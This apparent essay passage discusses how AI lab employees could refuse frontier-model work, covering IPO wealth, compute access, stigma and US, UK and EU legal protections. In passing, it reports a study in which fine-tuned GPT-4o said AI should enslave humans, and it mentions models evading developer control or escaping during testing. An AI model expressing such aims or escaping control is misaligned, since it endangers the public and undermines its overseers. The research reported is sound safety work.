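Some Anthropic employees had sold shares privately to investors before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The listing let many more do so. Insiders' agreements not to sell, called lock-ups, expire in stages. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and Fore reports that they can sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. MarketWatch calculates from the prospectus that directors, staff and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Nobody outside the company knows how many they sold.

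A lock-up gives people less reason to stay than vesting does, because employees already own shares that have vested but are still locked up. Former employees were also among those allowed to sell on the first day. Employees with locked-up shares do have a reason not to hurt the share price until they can sell, which could discourage a public resignation more than a quiet one.

Someone who has made $1 million after tax could live on $100,000 a year for a decade without another job. Many of Anthropic's longer-serving employees must now be in at least that position, so they can afford to object as few engineers or physicists ever could. Joseph Rotblat and Richard Ruquist had no such savings when they gave up weapons work. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question of departures on the day of the listing. It is too early to answer, because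 the shares have traded for only about two weeks and more become available for sale from 15 December.

Rich people don't always feel secure, though. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, told Axios that engineers with a lot of equity very often ask what would happen if their fortunes changed. Those who think AI will soon automate their own jobs have a particular reason to keep earning while they can. People used to being rich may also find a lower salary harder to accept than those who never had the money.

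Anthropic's seven founders, who together realised nearly $2 billion from the listing, have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake. With each stake worth about $19.9 billion, the pledges would send more than $100 billion to charity and leave each founder with roughly $4 billion. The founders may not be building AI to keep most of this money for themselves, but they still have a reason to care about the value of their shares. The more Anthropic is worth, the more good they can expect their gifts to do, so a generous person could have an even stronger reason to keep the company growing.

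Employees could also use their wealth to help others refuse. Paying 100 researchers $200,000 a year for two years after they resigned would cost $40 million, which is less than the average employee's holding at the offer price. One wealthy former employee could remove much of the financial risk for a large group of recent hires. The payments would not replace their unvested shares, but they would let people who mainly feared losing their income leave before the end of a vesting cliff.

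### Computing power as a reward

Top researchers told Axios that besides pay, they want plenty of chips, a say in what their company builds and room to follow their own technical ideas. Someone who has spent years developing an idea about how AI models learn may need thousands of chips to test it. A rich researcher can give up a salary and live on savings, but even $100 million would not buy enough computing power to compete with the leading AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

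An academic group works on a much smaller scale. If renting one advanced chip costs $2.50 an hour, one of Stanford's $75,000 grants buys 30,000 chip-hours. That would run an eight-chip machine for about five months, with nothing left for wages. A cluster of 10,000 chips would use up the same amount in three hours.

Public programmes partly fill this gap. Britain opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025, with 5,448 advanced chips for researchers to share. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource has given hundreds of projects time on government and industry machines since 2024. Researchers can use these machines to train modest models and experiment on existing ones. But training a leading model can take more than ten times as many chips as Isambard-AI has, so it would be too small even if all its users gave their time to one project.

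Newer companies are somewhere in between. Kahn and Goldman suggest that start-ups such as Thinking Machines may struggle to get enough chips, because manufacturers give priority to their biggest customers. But start-ups with few customers can use most of their chips for research. The established labs have to divide theirs between research, training and serving the public, and often complain that they don't have enough. Researchers at a company with a huge number of chips can't always use them, as Jan Leike's team found at OpenAI.

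### Safety research outside the labs

A researcher who leaves a lab can still do safety research, much of which requires a capable model but not the resources to train one from scratch. In 2025, for example, Jan Betley and colleagues, most of them outside the frontier labs, used OpenAI's public service for customising models to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. Many university groups could have afforded this experiment, which revealed an unexpected way for training to go wrong.

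Outsiders can also study the inner workings of models whose weights are public, test how well one model can monitor another, and work on theory. Some start-ups make this easier. Tinker, the first product from Thinking Machines, helps researchers customise open models. Policy work and explaining the issues to the public need very few chips.

Other questions are much harder to study from outside a lab. Only a lab can repeatedly train a frontier model in different ways to see which makes it safer, and findings from small or older models may not apply to the newest ones. The argument from access is therefore strongest for researchers who need to intervene in training, and quite weak for those who could do their work just as well on an open model.

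Independent researchers can also get access to a lab's systems without joining it. METR reviewed Anthropic's research this way, but it needed the company's permission and could not publish much of its most informative evidence. Governments would have to solve that problem by requiring labs to give outsiders access to their most capable models, rather than by funding a public programme to buy more chips.

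Employees who stay at Anthropic have one more form of influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a special class of stock for employees other than the founders. This stock lets them vote on a few matters but pays them nothing. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust that elects most of the board. An employee who hopes to use that vote for safety would have some reason to stay. But one vote among thousands would have little effect unless colleagues organised, and the founders would also have to agree with them.

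### How strong stigma would have to be

The Swiss figures give a rough idea of how little ordinary disapproval might cost a lab. Suppose working at Anthropic became so disreputable that the company had to pay everyone 15% more. If each of its 5,300 employees costs $1.2 million a year, the increase would be $180,000 per person, or about $950 million in total. Mowshowitz gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the increase would take less than 2% of a year's revenue. Swiss tobacco sellers are not much like Anthropic, but the company could afford the true premium even if it were several times as high.

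Stigma is therefore unlikely to be effective against a successful lab just by raising the wages it has to pay. It would have to make enough people unwilling to do the work at any realistic wage, like the participants who would not recommend the harmful option even for 50 francs. Whether many AI researchers would feel that way depends on whether they come to see building uncontrolled superintelligence as wrong in itself, since mild embarrassment about their employer would not be enough.

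The pressure would also affect people very differently. A new graduate who could earn $200,000 elsewhere and $800,000 at a lab would have to value her reputation, or her conscience, at more than $600,000 a year to turn the lab down, and she may have debts and no savings. Stigma might still deter her if it came from her professors and closest friends before she applied, when she had no unvested shares to lose and no lab colleagues to reassure her. Once she has joined and her shares have begun to vest, she has more reason to stay each month.

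For somebody who already has $40 million, another $1 million makes little difference to how they live, so a modest loss of respect could matter more than the money. People this wealthy are often early employees whose years of experience make them among the hardest to replace. They can refuse the work more easily than almost anyone else in the industry, and their refusal would do a lab more harm. But their wealth also lets them ignore the public, and most of the people whose opinion they value probably work in AI. A respected colleague who told them privately that the work had become indefensible might have more effect than protesters outside the office.

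The hardest people to influence are those who want the money and don't mind the work. Axios reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Dario Amodei is worried about new recruits joining Anthropic for the money rather than its mission. Stigma would make that problem worse if Anthropic responded by raising pay, because scrupulous candidates would still stay away and the job would become more attractive to everyone else.

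## Legal protection for researchers who refuse

A researcher who refuses a task may lose her job for it. Most American employees, including most staff at frontier labs, work at will, which means that their employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason. Legislators have made many exceptions for employees who report wrongdoing but far fewer for employees who refuse a task. Suppose Nora, the invented researcher who refused to work on a training run, had also told California's attorney general that her lab was illegally hiding a safety incident. The lab could not lawfully punish her for the report, but it could probably dismiss her for refusing the work if it could show that the refusal was the real reason.

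### Soldiers, nurses and engineers

American draft law gives objectors a much clearer status. Since 1940 it has excused from combat anyone who opposes "participation in war in any form" because of "religious training and belief". The Supreme Court extended this in 1965 and 1970 to people whose moral beliefs were as deep as religious ones. An objector had to convince his draft board that he was sincere, but not that he was right about war. He then served in a noncombatant role or did two years of civilian work. In 1971 the court refused to exempt men who objected only to the war in Vietnam. Jacob Coxon, who objected to the race more than to the technology, would have had the same difficulty under such a rule.

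Conscripts need an exemption partly because they can't resign. Many medical staff have a legal right to refuse certain work even though they can resign, under laws called conscience clauses. In 1973, months after the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide, Congress barred hospitals that received certain federal money from punishing doctors and nurses who refused on moral or religious grounds to help with abortions or sterilisations. A year later it gave similar protection to people who refuse to assist in research, if their employer has federal grants for biomedical or behavioural research. Enforcement is weak. A New York nurse who said her hospital had forced her to assist in an abortion sued under the 1973 law, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the law gave her no right to sue.

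Conditions on medical research grants are unlikely to help staff at frontier labs. A researcher with a religious objection has somewhat more protection, because American employers must accommodate religious practice unless doing so would impose a substantial burden on the business. But a lab could probably show such a burden if someone it had hired for pre-training refused to do it.

### A doctor who stopped work on a drug

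The closest American precedent for an AI researcher's refusal is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980). Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho, and in 1975 she was the only doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and old people. The formula contained saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The whole team agreed that this formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then, apparently after a directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula.

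Pierce told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. At a meeting in June she came to believe that Ortho was demoting her, although her salary would stay the same. She resigned the next day and later sued. Because Ortho had asked the court to dismiss the case without a trial, the court assumed in her favour that the dispute over loperamide was the only reason she had lost her job.

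The judges held that Pierce did not qualify for protection, but they created a new rule that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to do something that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate could come from legislation, regulations, court decisions or, in some cases, a profession's code of ethics, but not from an employee's own morals alone.

Pierce lost partly because of how she argued her case. She said that saccharin was controversial, not that it was harmful, and she accepted that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. She relied on the Hippocratic oath's general promise to do no harm and named no statute or detailed code that the work would break. The court also reasoned that she could not have hurt anyone by continuing, because Ortho could not test the drug on people until the Food and Drug Administration had a chance to block the trials. The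 majority feared that "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could determine whether a project continued. It added that employees remained free to refuse work they thought unethical, though they could be dismissed for refusing.

Justice Pashman dissented. He agreed with the new rule but thought Pierce should have had a trial. He listed four codes on medical experiments, including the Nuremberg Code, that might have supported her.

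The worry about chaos seems exaggerated, because letting one person refuse to work on a project does not give that person a veto over it. Ortho had already taken Pierce off the project and continued without her, and she was suing for damages, not for an order to stop the research.

An AI researcher who sued after a similar dismissal would have one advantage over Pierce. No regulator has to approve a training run, and a researcher who fears that a model could escape during testing inside the lab can argue that the work itself is dangerous, long before any release. But Pierce, unlike the researcher, belonged to a licensed profession with detailed codes. The Association for Computing Machinery's code tells members to avoid harm, which is about as general as the passage of the oath that Pierce relied on without success. Many of the researcher's colleagues would also testify that the work was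 reasonable.

### Refusing what is illegal or dangerous

Employees who refuse to break the law have much stronger legal protection. The New Jersey judges cited a California case from the same year, in which the state's highest court let an employee sue the oil company that he said had dismissed him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. California's labour code now protects such refusals directly. It covers an engineer at a large lab there who refuses to write a false public statement about catastrophic risk, because the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, bans such statements. It doesn't cover her if she refuses to help train a model that nobody could stop, because training one is legal.

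A few laws go further. New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 covers people who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health or safety. Since 2022, New York has protected employees who refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. Federal law lets lorry drivers refuse to drive a vehicle if they reasonably fear that its condition could seriously injure them or the public, once they have asked the employer to fix it.

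So a researcher in a lab's New York office may have a better claim than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco. The claim would still be risky, because a court might well decide that a disputed chance of human extinction, from a model that does not yet exist, is not a "specific" danger.

### What AI staff can report

Whistleblower laws written for AI are newer and mostly cover reporting rather than refusal. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, explains that the California law has two levels of protection. Any employee is protected when reporting to the authorities that a developer has broken the law, for instance by hiding a serious incident. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of such incidents are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must be that a single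 incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model evading its developer's control.

It is unclear which employees qualify for the second level. It may cover most people whose work touches on safety, or only a small team, and a pre-training researcher like Coxon could easily fall outside it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. Contractors have no protection, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The law also does not explicitly protect warnings to the public, so it would have been little help to Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks if Anthropic had objected to their posts.

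The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. In the earlier example, Nora would lose unvested shares worth $4.32 million, more than 400 times that amount, if her lab dismissed her after five months. A lawsuit is a more serious threat to the lab. She could seek damages and a court order, and once she had shown that her report contributed to the dismissal, the lab would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

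Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call it the strongest of the current proposals. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. As an example, they say it is unclear whether an employee who had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could have safely warned the government under existing federal law. Under the bill, workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay (Legisletter, *S. 1792*).

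The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also cover contractors. If neither becomes law before the current Congress ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposals. A separate bipartisan draft in the House would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That could put parts of SB 53 in doubt.

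The European Union protects more kinds of people. Its 2019 Whistleblowing Directive covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, among others, according to Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has explicitly covered violations of the EU's AI Act. A company that punishes someone who has made a report has to prove that the punishment was unrelated to the report. Whistleblowers can go to the press if the authorities fail to act, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. They can also write anonymously to the EU's AI Office through a secure channel it opened in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

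Much of this does not apply to the people who train frontier models. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, protection from retaliation depends on having a contract governed by EU law. Most researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic work in California, and Google DeepMind is based in London, outside the EU. Koivula and Koch also say it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from models used only inside a company, which is where Coxon expected the danger to begin.

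None of these rules would have required Anthropic to keep Coxon if he had stayed and refused to do pre-training. Reporting a danger first might help an objector a little, because the company would then have to show that it dismissed her for the refusal and not for the report. That would not be difficult if the company had her refusal in writing.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

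Companies can also use contracts to silence people who leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and its documents let it cancel the vested equity of those who would not sign, a harsher threat than the usual loss of unvested shares. The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After the news site Vox published the terms, Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise, and said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

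That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them were anonymous. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding vested pay
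- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

SB 53 has since required large developers in California to adopt a version of the second commitment, with monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly reports to senior management and the board. All four commitments were about speech, and none would have let someone refuse to work on a model and keep the job.

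Two years later, not every lab had adopted the first commitment. Steinhorn reports that researchers at Google DeepMind had contracts that barred them for life from expressing negative opinions about the company. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over the company's military contracts, made the clause public. Google then removed the restrictions on former staff from new hires' contracts but left existing contracts unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). By December, Steinhorn found, it was considering amending those too. Publicity brought change faster than legislation at both OpenAI and Google, but someone first had to risk money or a lawsuit to expose the terms.

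### A right to refuse work on superintelligence

The best argument for a statutory right to refuse is that it would let cautious people object without leaving the lab to less cautious ones. If they could turn down one project and keep their jobs, they would still be there to argue about the next. Managers and colleagues would also learn how many people objected.

Employers could reasonably object that a right to refuse would make a lab keep paying a pre-training researcher who had decided not to do pre-training. A hospital has plenty of other work for a nurse who will not assist at abortions, but a company with one main project may have little else for such a specialist to do. Some researchers might also claim a moral objection they don't hold so that they could stop the work and still stay employed until their shares vested. If half a team refused at once, the right would in effect be a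 veto over the project, which some of its supporters would hope for.

Legislators would first have to define the work that researchers could refuse. "Superintelligence" is too vague for a court to apply, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would include ordinary commercial models. The wording of Nora's imagined pledge would be easier to apply, because it covered only models meant to design their successors and relied on an outside auditor.

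They would then have to decide how close to that work an employee must be to have the right to refuse. Two Scottish midwives who coordinated a labour ward claimed the right under Britain's abortion law to refuse to supervise staff caring for abortion patients. The UK Supreme Court ruled against them in 2014 because the law protected only people who took part directly. On that reading, researchers who run the training could refuse, but an engineer who maintains the building's power supply could not. It is less clear whether infrastructure engineers and evaluators could refuse.

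Draft boards asked whether an objector was sincere, while New York's law requires a belief about danger to be reasonable. A sincerity test would spare judges from ruling on whether AI might kill everyone, but it would be easier to abuse. Draft law discouraged abuse by making objectors do other service. Similarly, the law could require a lab to offer an objector other work at the same salary. Her shares would stop vesting until she accepted it, so she would lose something by refusing but keep her livelihood.

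Such a law would also need an exception for emergencies. British doctors who object to abortion must still help when a woman's life is in danger, and someone monitoring a training run should not be able to walk out before handing over to a person who can stop it.

Staff could try to win such a right by contract instead. The union organisers at Google DeepMind want the right to refuse work they consider unethical, but Steinhorn reports that the company argues employees can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The company seems to have a strong case, because when British authorities force an employer to recognise a union, the law limits bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. The organisers would then have to persuade Google to discuss refusals voluntarily, and their main advantage would be that Google can't easily replace them.
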